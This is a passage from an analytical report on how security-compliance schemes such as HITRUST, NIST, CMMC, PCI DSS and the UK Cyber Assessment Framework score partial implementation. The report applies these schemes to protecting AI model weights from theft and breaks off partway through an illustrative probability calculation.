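Defenders of HITRUST can reply that implementation carries more weight than any other level, and that perfect documents for an absent control earn only 35 points. They can add that the company with unwritten rules is more fragile, so its lower score may be a fair forecast. This reply is somewhat persuasive for records that a company can start keeping properly next month, but less so for model weights, because better management later can't recover a stolen copy.

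Giving implementation even more weight would not fully answer the objection either. The Implemented level measures whether the organisation meets the requirement, but the requirement may be too weak. If it allowed text-message login codes, a company that used them everywhere could earn all 40 points despite the codes' known weakness. Every scheme that scores compliance with a list of controls has this problem, including strict met-or-unmet judgments.

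### Why averaging grades is unsafe

Grades such as "somewhat", "partially" and "mostly" are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Averaging them requires assigning them numbers, and the result depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose developer A is partially compliant on two practices, while developer B is fully compliant on one and non-compliant on the other. The table compares their averages under HITRUST's values and two invented sets of values that keep the five ratings in the same order.

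| Values from non-compliant to fully compliant | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 (HITRUST) | 50 | 50 |
| 0, 10, 30, 60, 100 | 30 | 50 |
| 0, 40, 70, 90, 100 | 70 | 50 |

The developers tie under HITRUST's values, B scores higher under the second set, and A scores higher under the third, although neither developer's security has changed. To choose among the sets, an assessor would need to know how much protection each grade provides, and the grades don't contain that information.

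Under HITRUST's bands, equal increases in points need not reflect equal improvements in the work. HITRUST's *Requirement Scoring Calculator* defines "partially compliant" as 33 to just under 66 percent, a range more than three times as wide as that of "fully compliant". A company that raises its coverage from 34 to 65 percent earns no additional points, but one that goes from 89 to 90 percent earns another quarter of the level's points.

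Averaging can also hide a missing control. In one of HITRUST's worked examples, a company needs a fire-protection policy for an office and two data centres. The office has no policy and rates 0 percent, while each data centre rates 50 percent. The average of 33.3 percent falls in the "partially compliant" band, so the final rating is 50 percent, the same as if the office had matched the data centres. In another example, the company's policy for network changes omits testing, but its policies for three other systems are complete. The average coverage is 91.75 percent, and the company receives full marks.

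Assessors can legitimately average proportions. If a control operates on 90 of 100 similar servers, an assessor can combine that 90 percent with the proportion from another group of servers. HITRUST also lets assessors give some sites more weight than others if they explain why. Averaging becomes a problem when the assessor converts proportions into grades and then treats the grades as measurements.

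An assessor can safely summarise grades by counting how many practices received each one or by reporting the lowest, since both methods use only the order of the grades. For model weights, the lowest grade matters especially because a thief needs only one way in. C2M2's rule for reaching a level also avoids averages, so a strong practice can't make up for a weak one.

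## The case for judging each practice met or unmet

NIST's four Tiers describe how whole organisations manage risk. NIST also publishes a method for judging single controls, in which an assessor records one of two findings, "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

The method appears in two manuals, Special Publication 800-53A, which covers the security controls that US federal agencies use, and Special Publication 800-171A, which covers a shorter set of requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Canada uses almost the same procedures for its contractors, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information*. NIST (2022) replaced the 2014 edition of 800-53A, but assessors still choose between the same two findings, according to The Art of Service's *Assessment Objectives and Determination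 Statements*.

### How an assessor reaches a verdict

NIST divides each requirement into "determination statements", short claims that are either true or false of the system, and the assessor checks these before judging the requirement as a whole. To check them, the assessor can examine documents, settings and logs, interview staff, or test a control by operating it and comparing the result with what should happen.

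*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), the current edition of 800-171A, illustrates the method with a requirement about privileged accounts, which have special powers such as changing security settings. The table applies the requirement's three statements to an invented AI developer whose policy reserves privileged accounts for its 12 system administrators.

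| What must be true | What the assessor finds | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has defined who may have a privileged account | Examine: the access policy names the 12 administrators | Satisfied |
| Only those people have privileged accounts | Examine: the system lists 13 such accounts. Interview: an administrator says the extra one went to a researcher for a project that has ended | Other than satisfied |
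| Those people must use ordinary accounts for work unrelated to security | Test: the assessor tries to open email from an administrator's privileged account, and the system refuses | Satisfied |

The developer fails the requirement, even though an administrator could fix the fault in minutes by closing one account. Because only one action remains, a C2M2 group might well grade the same control "largely implemented" and count it as performed.

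Ross and Pillitteri describe "satisfied" as a fully acceptable result and tell assessors to combine the findings on the separate statements into a decision about the requirement. The US Department of Defense's rules for contractors, reproduced in the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, are more explicit that one failed statement fails the whole requirement.

A finding of "satisfied" doesn't show how thoroughly the assessor checked the practice. NIST sets no minimum number of documents, interviews or tests, and the depth of the work can range from basic to comprehensive, so one assessor may record "satisfied" after reading a policy and another after weeks of testing. An assessor may also record "other than satisfied" for lack of information. Without the accompanying report, a reader can't tell a proven fault from a missing document, which is a particular problem when outsiders score AI companies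 from public material.

### Why supporters want only two answers

The first advantage of judging a practice met or unmet is that the developer and the assessor can settle the question by checking the same list. For example, they can check whether anyone who isn't on the approved list has a privileged account. To agree on how completely access was restricted, they would first have to decide whether to count accounts, servers or unfinished tasks. El-Emam and Jung's survey also suggested that assessors find the line just below "fully" easier to understand than the one C2M2 uses as its pass mark.

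Clear questions also make it clear what engineers have to do. If only 12 named people may have privileged accounts, an engineer who finds a thirteenth person with one knows to remove that person's access, whereas a target of "largely implemented" leaves the engineer to ask which part can wait. This clarity matters even more in a contract, because the customer and the supplier both need to know what the supplier has promised.

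Odian (2022), an assessor of payment card security, describes in *PCI DSS 4.0* clients who think a requirement can count as met because the risk is low. He thinks they are confusing a compliance check with a risk assessment. A company can do both, but the low risk belongs in the explanation of why it left the requirement unmet.

Supporters also argue that an attacker will look for whatever is unfinished. A thief who steals the researcher's password gets the thirteenth account's access, regardless of how the other 12 are protected. Credit for those 12 would reward the developer for securing accounts the thief didn't need. This argument is strong when an attacker can find the gap and use it to reach the weights, but weaker when the unfinished control still slows the attacker down or raises the chance of detection.

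Finally, outsiders can disprove a met-or-unmet claim more easily than a graded one. "Only our 12 administrators have privileged accounts" is disproved as soon as someone finds a privileged account belonging to anyone else. The same discovery would not necessarily disprove "Our account controls are largely implemented", because the developer can reply that the grade allowed for a few exceptions. An auditor or a former employee can therefore challenge the first claim with a single piece of evidence, and a company that signs a false claim of that kind may face legal consequences.

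However, a developer can make a claim easier to satisfy by choosing its terms. NIST lets the organisation fill in the list of permitted people, a blank it calls an "organization-defined parameter". If the invented developer's policy had allowed every researcher a privileged account, hundreds of people could have had one and all three statements might still have been satisfied. Outsiders therefore need to see the list as well as the met-or-unmet judgment.

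### When a nearly finished control looks like an absent one

Critics object that judging a practice only as met or unmet discards too much information, because a developer with one forgotten account gets the same result as one that gives everyone a privileged account and has no policy.

Supporters reply that the missing detail is in the determination statements. In the 2014 edition of 800-53A, NIST divides its backup control into seven such statements. Six cover three kinds of information, with one statement for each kind on whether the organisation has set a backup schedule and another on whether it keeps to that schedule. The seventh covers whether the organisation protects the backups where it stores them.

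Suppose an AI developer backs up everything on time but leaves the copies, including copies of its weights, on a poorly protected server. It satisfies six statements and fails the seventh. A developer with no backups and no schedule fails at least the first six. The results distinguish the two developers and also identify the first one's fault, which the grade "largely implemented" would not do.

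The same example shows the risk of turning the findings into a percentage. Six out of seven is about 86 percent, which would fall in the top band of the ISO/IEC scale, even though the one failed statement concerns the weakness that would matter most to someone trying to steal the weights.

Finer statements work less well when the problem is how widely a practice is applied. The statement that only certain people have privileged accounts fails whether there is one extra account or 500. An assessor could write a separate statement for each system or department, but the list would soon get very long, so it is simpler to record the number of extra accounts in the notes. The Pentagon requires something similar of its assessors, who must explain why the evidence for each failed statement falls short.

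Another solution, from NIST, is to let an organisation sort its "other than satisfied" findings into subcategories by how serious the weaknesses are and how much harm they could do. This is a form of grading, but it applies only to failures and can't turn one into a pass. Unlike C2M2's implementation grades, it also measures how important a gap is.

The objection is much weaker inside a company, then, because managers can read the statements, the notes and any severity ratings. It remains serious for outsiders, who may see only a list of requirements marked met or unmet. When NIST announced the draft of the current edition of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it wanted assessors to determine "the extent to which" controls are correctly in place and produce the desired outcome. It wrote that control assessments "are not about checklists,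 simple pass/fail results" or paperwork for inspections.

### How the Pentagon dropped its maturity levels

The Department of Defense has tried both maturity grades and met-or-unmet judgments on its contractors. Until recently, it mostly relied on bidders' own statements that they met NIST's requirements, according to the department's final rule for its current programme, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

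The first version of CMMC, which the Pentagon published in January 2020, added a graded scale of management. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* (2020) sorted 171 practices into five cumulative levels and set a standard of management for each level:

| Level | Name | What the contractor had to show about its management |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performed | Nothing beyond carrying out the practices, even if staff did so ad hoc |
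| 2 | Documented | A policy and written practices |
| 3 | Managed | A plan with the resources to carry it out |
| 4 | Reviewed | Reviews and measurements of whether its activities worked |
| 5 | Optimizing | A standard, improved approach across the organisation |

A contractor was certified at the lower of its two results, so one that performed every practice at Level 3 but had only the policies and documents for Level 2 would be certified at Level 2. The Pentagon reasoned, much as HITRUST did, that the more deeply an activity is ingrained in an organisation, the more likely staff are to keep doing it under stress.

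In March 2021 the Pentagon began an internal review of its cybersecurity certification programme, drawing on more than 850 public comments. It announced a second version that November. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0 Updates and Way Forward* (2021) removed two of the five levels, all practices unique to CMMC, and "all maturity processes from all levels". The changes were meant to "streamline and improve implementation" of the programme.

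A separate announcement, the Department of Defense's *Strategic Direction for Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2021), listed the goals as a simpler standard, clearer requirements and closer oversight of assessors. The Pentagon also wanted to concentrate the most demanding standards on companies supporting its highest-priority programmes. Contractors had complained about the scheme's scope and feared more red tape, according to The Record's *Pentagon issues revised cyber standards for contractors*. Federal News Network's commentary *The Pentagon's new cybersecurity model is better, but still an incremental solution* (2022) treated the change as essentially an admission that the first version was too complex and costly.

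These reasons concern cost and clarity. The Pentagon did not claim that maturity grades had misled it about any contractor's security. The first version of CMMC graded how contractors managed their practices, not how much of each practice they had in place, so the Pentagon was not abandoning grades such as "partially implemented". Supporters of met-or-unmet judgments can fairly cite CMMC as evidence that maturity grades are a heavy burden across an industry of more than 300,000 companies. The burden would matter less for the few wealthy companies that train the most advanced AI models.

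### The contractor rule now in force

The Department of Defense (2025) brought the second version into its contracting rules on 10 November 2025. Assessors mark each requirement MET, NOT MET or not applicable. They can't accept drafts or unapproved policies as evidence, and they mark an unimplemented requirement NOT MET even if the contractor has a plan to finish it.

At CMMC Level 2, the score starts at 110, and each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points. A contractor with at least 88 points can pass conditionally if it has a plan to meet the requirements that the rule allows it to postpone, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *DoD Issues Final Rule Establishing CMMC Program*.

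The Pentagon gives partial credit for two measures. A contractor that requires multifactor authentication only for remote and privileged users loses three points instead of five. So does one that encrypts its data with a product that lacks the required federal validation. The Pentagon explains that these two measures can be partly effective even when a contractor hasn't completed them properly. Partial credit changes only the points, and the finding must still be one of the same three.

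MET also covers some incomplete controls. Assessors must mark a control MET if it has a temporary deficiency that the contractor is reviewing and making progress on correcting, or an "enduring exception" that the contractor has described in its security plan. The rule seems intended to distinguish a working control that has developed a fault from one that nobody finished. That is reasonable, since every large system has some fault awaiting repair. But a customer who sees only MET won't know whether a fault is still open, so this version of the method can hide unfinished work in much the same way as "largely implemented".

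### The card industry's short-lived middle verdict

The payment card industry has also experimented with a finding between pass and fail. Its security standard, PCI DSS, applies to companies that handle card data. When the PCI Security Standards Council released version 4.0 in March 2022, it gave assessors a new finding, "In Place with Remediation", alongside "In Place", "Not in Place", "Not Applicable" and "Not Tested".

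The new finding applied when a company had let a requirement lapse and then corrected the problem. Cumberland and Holloway's *The New Approach To Reporting* gives examples such as security patches installed after the 30-day limit, a missed quarterly vulnerability scan, and the accidental storage of unencrypted card numbers. The Council wanted companies to treat security as continuous work and to see which areas needed improvement from year to year.

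The finding lasted nine months before Goodspeed (2022) announced its withdrawal on the Council's blog on 5 December, in *Changes to PCI DSS v4.0 Reporting*. She wrote that stakeholders considered the finding valuable but that their feedback suggested there might be a better way to achieve the same goal. The formal notice, *PCI DSS v4.0 Reporting Updates* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2022), followed nine days later and left the security requirements unchanged.

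*PCI DSS 4.0* (2022), by usd, a firm that carries out these assessments, gives a more specific reason. Members of two of the Council's advisory bodies worried that the finding would falsely suggest that there were different qualities of compliance. Presumably they expected banks and customers to treat a company with several repaired lapses as second-rate, even though it had passed.

The Council then moved the information to a separate worksheet for "items noted for improvement" and later withdrew that too. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Items Noted for Improvement (INFI) Worksheet Discontinued* explains that the worksheet created "business challenges" that outweighed its benefits and that some people had used it in ways the Council did not intend. The Council does not describe the challenges or the unintended uses.

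The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 ROC Template* now lists four findings and no longer includes one between "In Place" and "Not in Place". After a minor lapse, an assessor checks that the company has corrected the fault, has since performed the control properly and has a process for continuing to do so. The assessor then uses judgement to choose between those two findings.

The episode supports using two verdicts, because the Council tried twice to record something in between and gave up both times. But the published reasons are about how people reacted to the extra information, and they don't include any finding that assessors applied the middle verdict inaccurately. The middle verdict also differed from a grade such as "partially implemented", because the company was supposed to have fixed the problem by the time an assessor recorded that verdict.

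A lapse in protecting model weights would be worth reporting even after it was fixed. If a developer left a copy of its weights unprotected for a month and then secured it, an assessor could correctly judge the practice "in place" on the day of the assessment, but someone might already have stolen the weights. An assessor who wants to keep the verdict binary could report the lapse separately, with its dates, and say whether anyone has checked for signs of theft from that period.

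### Whether the SL5 Standard allows a yes or no

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues is a useful test of the method because it applies NIST's style of control to AI developers. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit industry group behind the draft, wants developers to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft's controls as an overlay to NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that assessors check using 800-53A. They reproduce NIST's wording for each control, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance for AI developers. An assessor could start with NIST's existing determination statements, but someone would have to write new ones for the added guidance. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips, and later versions are supposed to add the rest.

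In the draft, a Red Zone is a physically hardened area where people may work with protected information. A Weight Enclave is an isolated part of the network whose systems have direct access to the weights. The table shows how well some of the requirements suit a met-or-unmet judgment.

| Requirement | Can an assessor answer yes or no? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security vestibules at every Red Zone entrance and exit | Yes | One unprotected door is enough to fail |
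| At least two authorised people present in a Red Zone at all times | Yes | Entry records could show a breach |
| No interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave | Yes | An assessor can test whether the system permits it |
| Approval by two people for sensitive commands | Partly | The developer decides which commands count |
| Human review of incoming data that automated screening has quarantined | Partly | The developer may review everything or a "sufficient" sample |
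| Detection of malicious content in incoming data | Not as written | The developer sets the detection thresholds, and nobody knows how to make detection reliable |

The wording is therefore definite enough for an assessor to judge many of the physical and access controls met or unmet. The requirement for two-person approval is almost as definite. An assessor can check that a senior custodian of the weights takes part in approving operations on them, but two developers could choose very different lists of sensitive commands and both pass.

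Detection is much harder to judge. Thiergart and colleagues require detection systems to resist deliberate evasion, but also describe reliable detection as an open research problem and current defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An assessor who took the requirement literally would have to mark it unmet for every developer. A supporter of strict judgments might accept that result as accurate, but it would not distinguish a developer with the best available defences from one with none, and neither could improve its result until researchers had solved the problem.

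The drafters would remove part of the difficulty by separating what developers can do now from what they can't. The draft already requires developers to receive outside data in a staging area physically separate from their internal systems, and to keep it there until it passes screening. An assessor can judge both duties met or unmet. The screening's effectiveness against a skilled attacker's data would be better expressed as a measured detection rate than as a verdict or an implementation grade.

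## Grading first and then applying a cut-off

The third method is to grade each practice and then apply a cut-off, a separate rule for which grades pass. C2M2 already does this when it counts "largely implemented" as performed. Managers keep the grades, while customers and regulators get the yes or no they need to make a decision.

The effect of a cut-off depends largely on whether it applies to each grade or to a combined result. Britain's Cyber Assessment Framework lets a regulator set a minimum for each item that an assessor grades. HITRUST and the inspectors general of US federal agencies combine many grades first and apply the cut-off to the result, so strong practices can make up for weak ones.

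### A middle grade with its own checklist

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote the *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* for organisations that provide essential services. The framework lists 41 outcomes that such an organisation might need to achieve. The organisation or an outside body grades each outcome "achieved", "not achieved" or, in some cases, "partially achieved".

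NCSC guides these judgments with "indicators of good practice", which are short statements about how an organisation works. The table paraphrases some indicators for the outcome on managing risk.

| Grade | Statements that must be true | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not achieved | At least one | The organisation assesses risks only once or never; risks wait for long periods for a senior decision |
| Partially achieved | All | Risk assessments take account of well-understood threats; they produce clear security requirements |
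| Achieved | All | Risk assessments rest on clear assumptions about threats; the organisation understands in detail how an attacker could disrupt its essential work |

"Partially achieved" therefore describes a specific, less demanding version of the outcome. An assessor judges it much like a met-or-unmet requirement, by checking whether every statement on a list is true, whereas a C2M2 group has to estimate how much work remains. NCSC adds that partial achievement must bring worthwhile security benefits and should mean more than "giving credit for doing something vaguely relevant".

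Some outcomes have no middle grade. One of these covers the board's direction of security, which an organisation normally fails if senior managers consider themselves exempt from some policies. An AI developer whose research leaders ignored the rules on copying weights would get no partial credit for it.

The lists don't cover every case. For example, an organisation might match none of the "not achieved" statements but only most of the "partially achieved" ones. NCSC leaves such cases to expert judgement and warns against using the indicators as an inflexible checklist. An organisation can also earn "achieved" without matching a particular indicator if another measure serves the same purpose.

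A regulator or other oversight body, not NCSC, decides which grades pass. It does this by choosing a "profile", which sets out the grade expected for each outcome. The profile may require "achieved" for some outcomes, accept "partially achieved" for others and leave some out. A body that wanted to protect model weights could require "achieved" for access control while accepting "partially achieved" for staff training.

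NCSC suggests basing a profile on the kind of attack an organisation should withstand, which resembles RAND's approach to security levels. But an existing profile might be too weak for model weights. UK Government Security, which publishes guidance for departments that use the framework, does not expect a system for information marked OFFICIAL, the lowest UK classification, to be impenetrable to an advanced state attacker. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop such attackers.

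### Why England's health service adopted the framework

Health and care organisations in England use an online self-assessment, the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, to show that they protect patients' data. From 2018 it was based on ten standards from the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of health information. The toolkit began moving to NCSC's framework on 2 September 2024 (National Data Guardian, 2024).

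Hospital trusts and other large public bodies made the change first, and some independent providers and genomics organisations followed in September 2025, according to NHS England's *Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF)-aligned Data Security and Protection Toolkit (DSPT)*. NHS England, which runs the health service, intends to move everyone eventually.

NHS England's *CAF-aligned DSPT* (2024), a joint statement with the National Data Guardian, explains that the new version of the DSPT concentrates on outcomes "instead of simply passing or failing defined security controls". NHS England wanted local staff to judge for themselves which measures suited their organisation and to respond to new threats. It also wanted to raise its expectations each year on a published timetable, so that organisations could plan their spending. The statement gives no evidence that the older method had misjudged anyone's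 security.

The health service still uses pass-or-fail verdicts. Organisations aim for an overall result of "standards met", but they now reach it differently. The health version has 47 outcomes, which organisations will assess over several years, according to a board paper from NHS Humber and North Yorkshire ICB (2024), a regional health body. Independent auditors check the self-assessments.

NHS England sets an expected grade for each outcome, and sometimes it expects only the middle one. NHS England's *Principle B4 System security* sets "partially achieved" as the expected grade for designing security into systems from the start. An organisation that partially or fully achieves this outcome meets the expectation, and anyone who sees only "standards met" can't tell which grade it received. But NHS England can later raise the expected grade without writing a new scale.

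### Level 4 in the US government

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires an annual review of each US agency's security. The agency's inspector general, an independent watchdog, usually carries it out. Inspectors general once answered mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agency had given its staff security training. These answers made it hard to judge effectiveness consistently, according to CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024). CIGIE is the council that represents the inspectors general. Between 2015 and 2017, the council and other federal bodies replaced the questions with five maturity levels:

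- Level 1, ad hoc: staff react to problems without formal policies.
- Level 2, defined: the agency has written policies, but staff don't follow them consistently.
- Level 3, consistently implemented: staff follow the policies, but the agency lacks good measures of whether they work.
- Level 4, managed and measurable: the agency measures results and makes changes based on them.
- Level 5, optimized: the policies have become routine, and the agency updates them as threats change.

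The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the reviews, treats level 4 as effective. Under this cut-off, an agency could apply every policy consistently and still fall short because it doesn't measure the results. HITRUST gives measurement much less weight, only 10 points out of 100.

Inspectors general grade individual questions and combine those grades into ratings for five areas: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Until fiscal 2023 they were normally supposed to use the most common grade as the rating. OMB's guidance for fiscal 2020 and 2021 strongly encouraged them to call a programme effective if at least three of the five areas reached level 4. They could depart from this rule because of an agency's mission, resources or particular problems.

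### GAO's dispute with OMB

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised both the two-value verdict and the way inspectors general reached it. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) compared the fiscal 2020 results of 23 large civilian agencies. Inspectors general had judged seven of the agencies' programmes effective. The table shows some of the ratings behind the verdicts.

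| Agency | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice, Labor and Interior (same ratings) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| Office of Personnel Management | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Not effective |
| Treasury | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| Energy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Effective |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
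| Homeland Security | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Effective |

Justice, Labor and Interior each needed level 4 in only one more area to pass. The Office of Personnel Management was much further behind, but all four were rated "not effective." GAO argued that Congress couldn't tell from that rating which agencies faced the greatest risk or needed the most help.

The three agencies marked effective in the table had all missed OMB's threshold. An official from the Energy inspector general's office told GAO that the office's reviews had found no systemic problems. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general considered level 3 effective and had not tested for anything higher. Homeland Security's inspector general wrote that the department had reached level 4 in three areas, although the published ratings show two. An official explained that the verdict came from raw scores, while the published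 ratings also included a judgement about risk.

Treasury and Energy had the same five ratings, but their inspectors general found Energy's programme effective and Treasury's not effective. The next year Energy's ratings did not change, yet its inspector general found the programme not effective, as the tables in GAO's *FISMA Implementation* show.

In 2022, GAO recommended that OMB explain when inspectors general should use the normal threshold and when they could use another method. It also recommended an overall scale with more values than "effective" and "not effective".

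OMB rejected both of GAO's proposals. It said that clearer rules about exceptions would complicate the audits and might limit the inspectors general's independence. It also argued that adding layers to the overall scale would not give a clearer picture and that the existing criteria were sufficient. GAO answered that it had asked OMB to change only the verdict that followed from the five maturity levels, not the levels themselves. In December 2023, OMB's director wrote to GAO that the existing scale already allowed for context and nuance.

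OMB told GAO in December 2023 that it now agreed with the first recommendation, and its 2025 guidance encouraged inspectors general to use a single scoring method based on managing risk. GAO now counts that recommendation as implemented. The request for a finer overall scale remains open, and as of August 2026, OMB had told GAO that it does not plan to act on it.

Most of the inspectors general who commented and officials at the US cybersecurity agency agreed with GAO about the scale and liked the idea of graduated verdicts. A health department official raised another concern, that a public "not effective" rating might encourage attacks.

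OMB's position is stronger than it may look, because its annual report to Congress already included the ratings for the five areas, which a reader could use to distinguish Justice from the Office of Personnel Management. GAO's argument concerns readers who see only the verdict, and a graduated scale would be an easy improvement for them. But it would not have fixed the inconsistency between Energy and Treasury, because inspectors general who draw different conclusions from identical grades can also do so with four possible verdicts.

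### Rising grades and an unchanged pass rate

A cut-off can also make progress hard to see. CIGIE compared the results of 84 to 86 agencies a year from fiscal 2020 to 2023. Average ratings rose by 11.6 percent for Recover, 11.0 percent for Detect, 3.8 percent for Respond and 1.3 percent for Protect, and fell by 4.7 percent for Identify. The share of agencies with effective programmes stayed near 60 percent.

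This share is much higher than in GAO's reports, where five to eight of the 23 agencies passed each year from 2017 to 2022. CIGIE also counted about 60 smaller agencies, which passed more often.

The share probably stayed flat partly because much of the improvement happened below the cut-off. The average rating over the four years was between 2.98 and 3.49 in every area. An agency that rises from level 2 to level 3 raises the average but still doesn't pass, and one that rises from level 4 to level 5 had already passed.

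Changes in the number of questions also complicate the comparison. The number went from 52 to 57, then to 20 and then to 40. When inspectors general began to concentrate on 20 core questions in 2022, effective ratings rose by 12 percent among the largest agencies and fell by 9 percent among the smaller ones, while the total held steady. CIGIE matched the questions across years as far as it could, but some of the change in the averages may still come from changes in the questions.

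### How the FDIC reached level 4

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures Americans' bank deposits, passed the cut-off in 2021 with serious known weaknesses. Its programme had been at level 3 the year before. FDIC OIG's *The FDIC’s Information Security Program*, a summary from the agency's Office of Inspector General, reports both the level 4 rating and these problems:

- The FDIC had 176 unfinished plans to correct high- or moderate-risk weaknesses, with completion dates that went back as far as March 2010.
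- The inspector general had reported problems with administrator accounts, which attackers particularly want, in each of four audits since 2017.
- Ten systems were in use without the required security authorisation.
- The agency had no defined procedures for managing risks from its suppliers.

The FDIC's information security programme got 4 for Protect, Respond and Recover, 3 for Identify and 2 for Detect, according to Reg Report's *FDIC info security program rated ‘4’ under FISMA metrics, but weaknesses noted*. The most common rating was 4, so that became the overall result. The average was 3.4 and the lowest was 2, so three reasonable summaries of the same ratings give quite different impressions of the agency.

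The rule also favoured the higher level in a tie. The agency reached level 4 again the following year, and FDIC OIG (2022) warned that breaking ties this way could leave significant risks out of the rating. Ties did not decide the overall result in 2021, because three areas were rated 4, but they could have affected the ratings for individual areas.

Inspectors general have used averages since fiscal 2023 and no longer have to round them to a whole level. A low rating therefore affects the result, but an average of maturity levels has the same weakness as HITRUST's averages, because nobody has shown that the levels are equally far apart. Inspectors general can also still pass a programme that scores below 4. In CIGIE's example, an agency averages 3.4 on the core questions and 3.7 on the rest, and its inspector general calls the programme effective because it has made progress on old weaknesses.

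The auditors published the weaknesses together with the rating and cautioned that level 4 did not mean the FDIC was safe from attack, so a reader of the whole report would not have been misled. The agency's leaders said they were "pleased" with the score and agreed to make the recommended improvements, according to Nextgov's *FDIC to Strengthen IT Security Following IG Audit* (2021). But the backlog is hard to reconcile with the description of level 4, in which an agency uses measurements to make necessary changes.

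An AI developer with similar results could earn a good overall rating while its administrator accounts remained an easy route to the weights. A minimum score for each practice would prevent this.

### HITRUST's pass mark

HITRUST's cut-off falls between these two approaches. HITRUST averages the scores within each domain and requires every domain to reach the pass mark. The mark is 62 for the r2, its fullest assessment, and 83 for the two lighter ones, which score only implementation. A company that does not pass gets a "validated-only" report, which states that the company did not qualify for certification.

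The hospital that left its researchers' Macs unencrypted scored 62.5 for that requirement. If every other requirement in the domain had the same score, the domain would pass by half a point.

Averaging can also let a domain meet the cut-off when one control is much weaker than the others. Suppose a domain has five requirements. A company has perfect policies, procedures and implementation for four of them but measures nothing, so each scores 75. For the fifth, the search for stray copies of weights, it has no policy or procedure and covers only a quarter of its systems. That requirement gets 25 percent of the 40 points for implementation, or 10 points. The domain's average is (4 × 75 + 10) / 5 = 62, which is just enough to meet the cut-off.

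The higher pass mark doesn't rule this out. In a lighter assessment, a company that fully implemented five of a domain's six requirements and ignored the sixth would average 83.3. HITRUST's *Certification Thresholds Scoring Examples* confirms that companies can be certified with gaps, some of which require a plan of correction.

A customer might not see any of this, because HITRUST gives a certified company a certification letter that the company can share without the rest of the report, so that it discloses only what its customers need. This protects sensitive details, but it also hides the grades from customers, and those grades were supposed to be the advantage of grading first.

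HITRUST also certifies the security of AI systems already in use. A company must first earn one of the ordinary certifications, then average at least 62 or 83, depending on the type of assessment, across all the AI security requirements. Because this is one average instead of one per domain, a company has even more room to offset a weak control with strong ones.

### Whether scores bunch just above the line

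A cut-off may also influence the grades. A company with 60 points has a strong reason to find the two more it needs to pass, perhaps by writing a missing policy, while one with 62 gains nothing towards its certificate by improving further. Assessors may also round up near misses. Either would leave unusually many scores just above the pass mark and unusually few just below it.

Officials who spoke to GAO thought that cut-offs affect behaviour. Most inspectors general opposed lowering the threshold to level 3 because they feared that agencies would lose their incentive to adopt more automation and monitoring. An official at the Social Security Administration complained that a single employee who missed security training could make the agency non-compliant. The agency then had to spend money on its rating when that money might have reduced larger risks.

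Nobody appears to have measured bunching in these schemes, but GAO's tables allow a rough check. The next table shows how many of the 23 agencies had each number of areas at level 4 or 5. An agency needed three such areas to meet OMB's threshold.

| Areas at level 4 or 5 | Agencies in fiscal 2020 | Agencies in fiscal 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 (the threshold) | 0 | 0 |
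| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

If agencies or inspectors general had been aiming for the minimum, some agencies should have had exactly three areas at level 4. None did in either year. This is only modest evidence against bunching, because the sample is small and the ratings for whole areas could hide bunching in the answers to individual questions.

The leniency in these tables is in the verdicts. Over the two years, inspectors general found all eight programmes that met the threshold effective, along with four that missed it. Those who made exceptions left the low grades in place and explained their decisions, which let GAO find the inconsistencies. If they had raised the grades instead, the verdicts would have looked consistent and the problem would have been much harder to detect.

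A company that grades its own practices and wants to announce a pass has more reason to adjust the grades than an inspector general does. Outsiders could not detect this by looking for grades bunched just above the cut-off, because too few companies train the most advanced models for a pattern to stand out. A reviewer could instead regrade the practices that only just passed, using the original evidence.

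## Does partial implementation give partial protection?

For some practices, implementing most of a control gives most of its protection, but for others the unfinished part can cancel out the rest. People who prefer grades usually assume the first, and people who prefer met-or-unmet judgments usually assume the second. Simple arithmetic helps to tell which assumption fits a given practice. Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret, because most of it comes from the insurance industry and concerns ordinary crime.

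### Thirty-six copies out of 40

A hypothetical AI developer must keep all 40 copies of its weights in controlled storage, but it has put only 36 there and left the other four on researchers' servers. Its coverage is 90 percent. An assessor who applied the ISO/IEC bands to that percentage, which isn't what the bands were designed for, would call the practice fully achieved. A group using C2M2 might see moving the last four copies as one remaining action and choose "largely implemented". Under a binary test, the practice is unmet.

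Suppose that an attacker who tries to steal a controlled copy has a 1 percent chance of success, and one who tries to steal an uncontrolled copy has a 20 percent chance. An attacker who picks one copy at random then succeeds 2.9 percent of the time:

(36/40 × 1%) + (4/40 × 20%) = 0.9% + 2% = 2.9%

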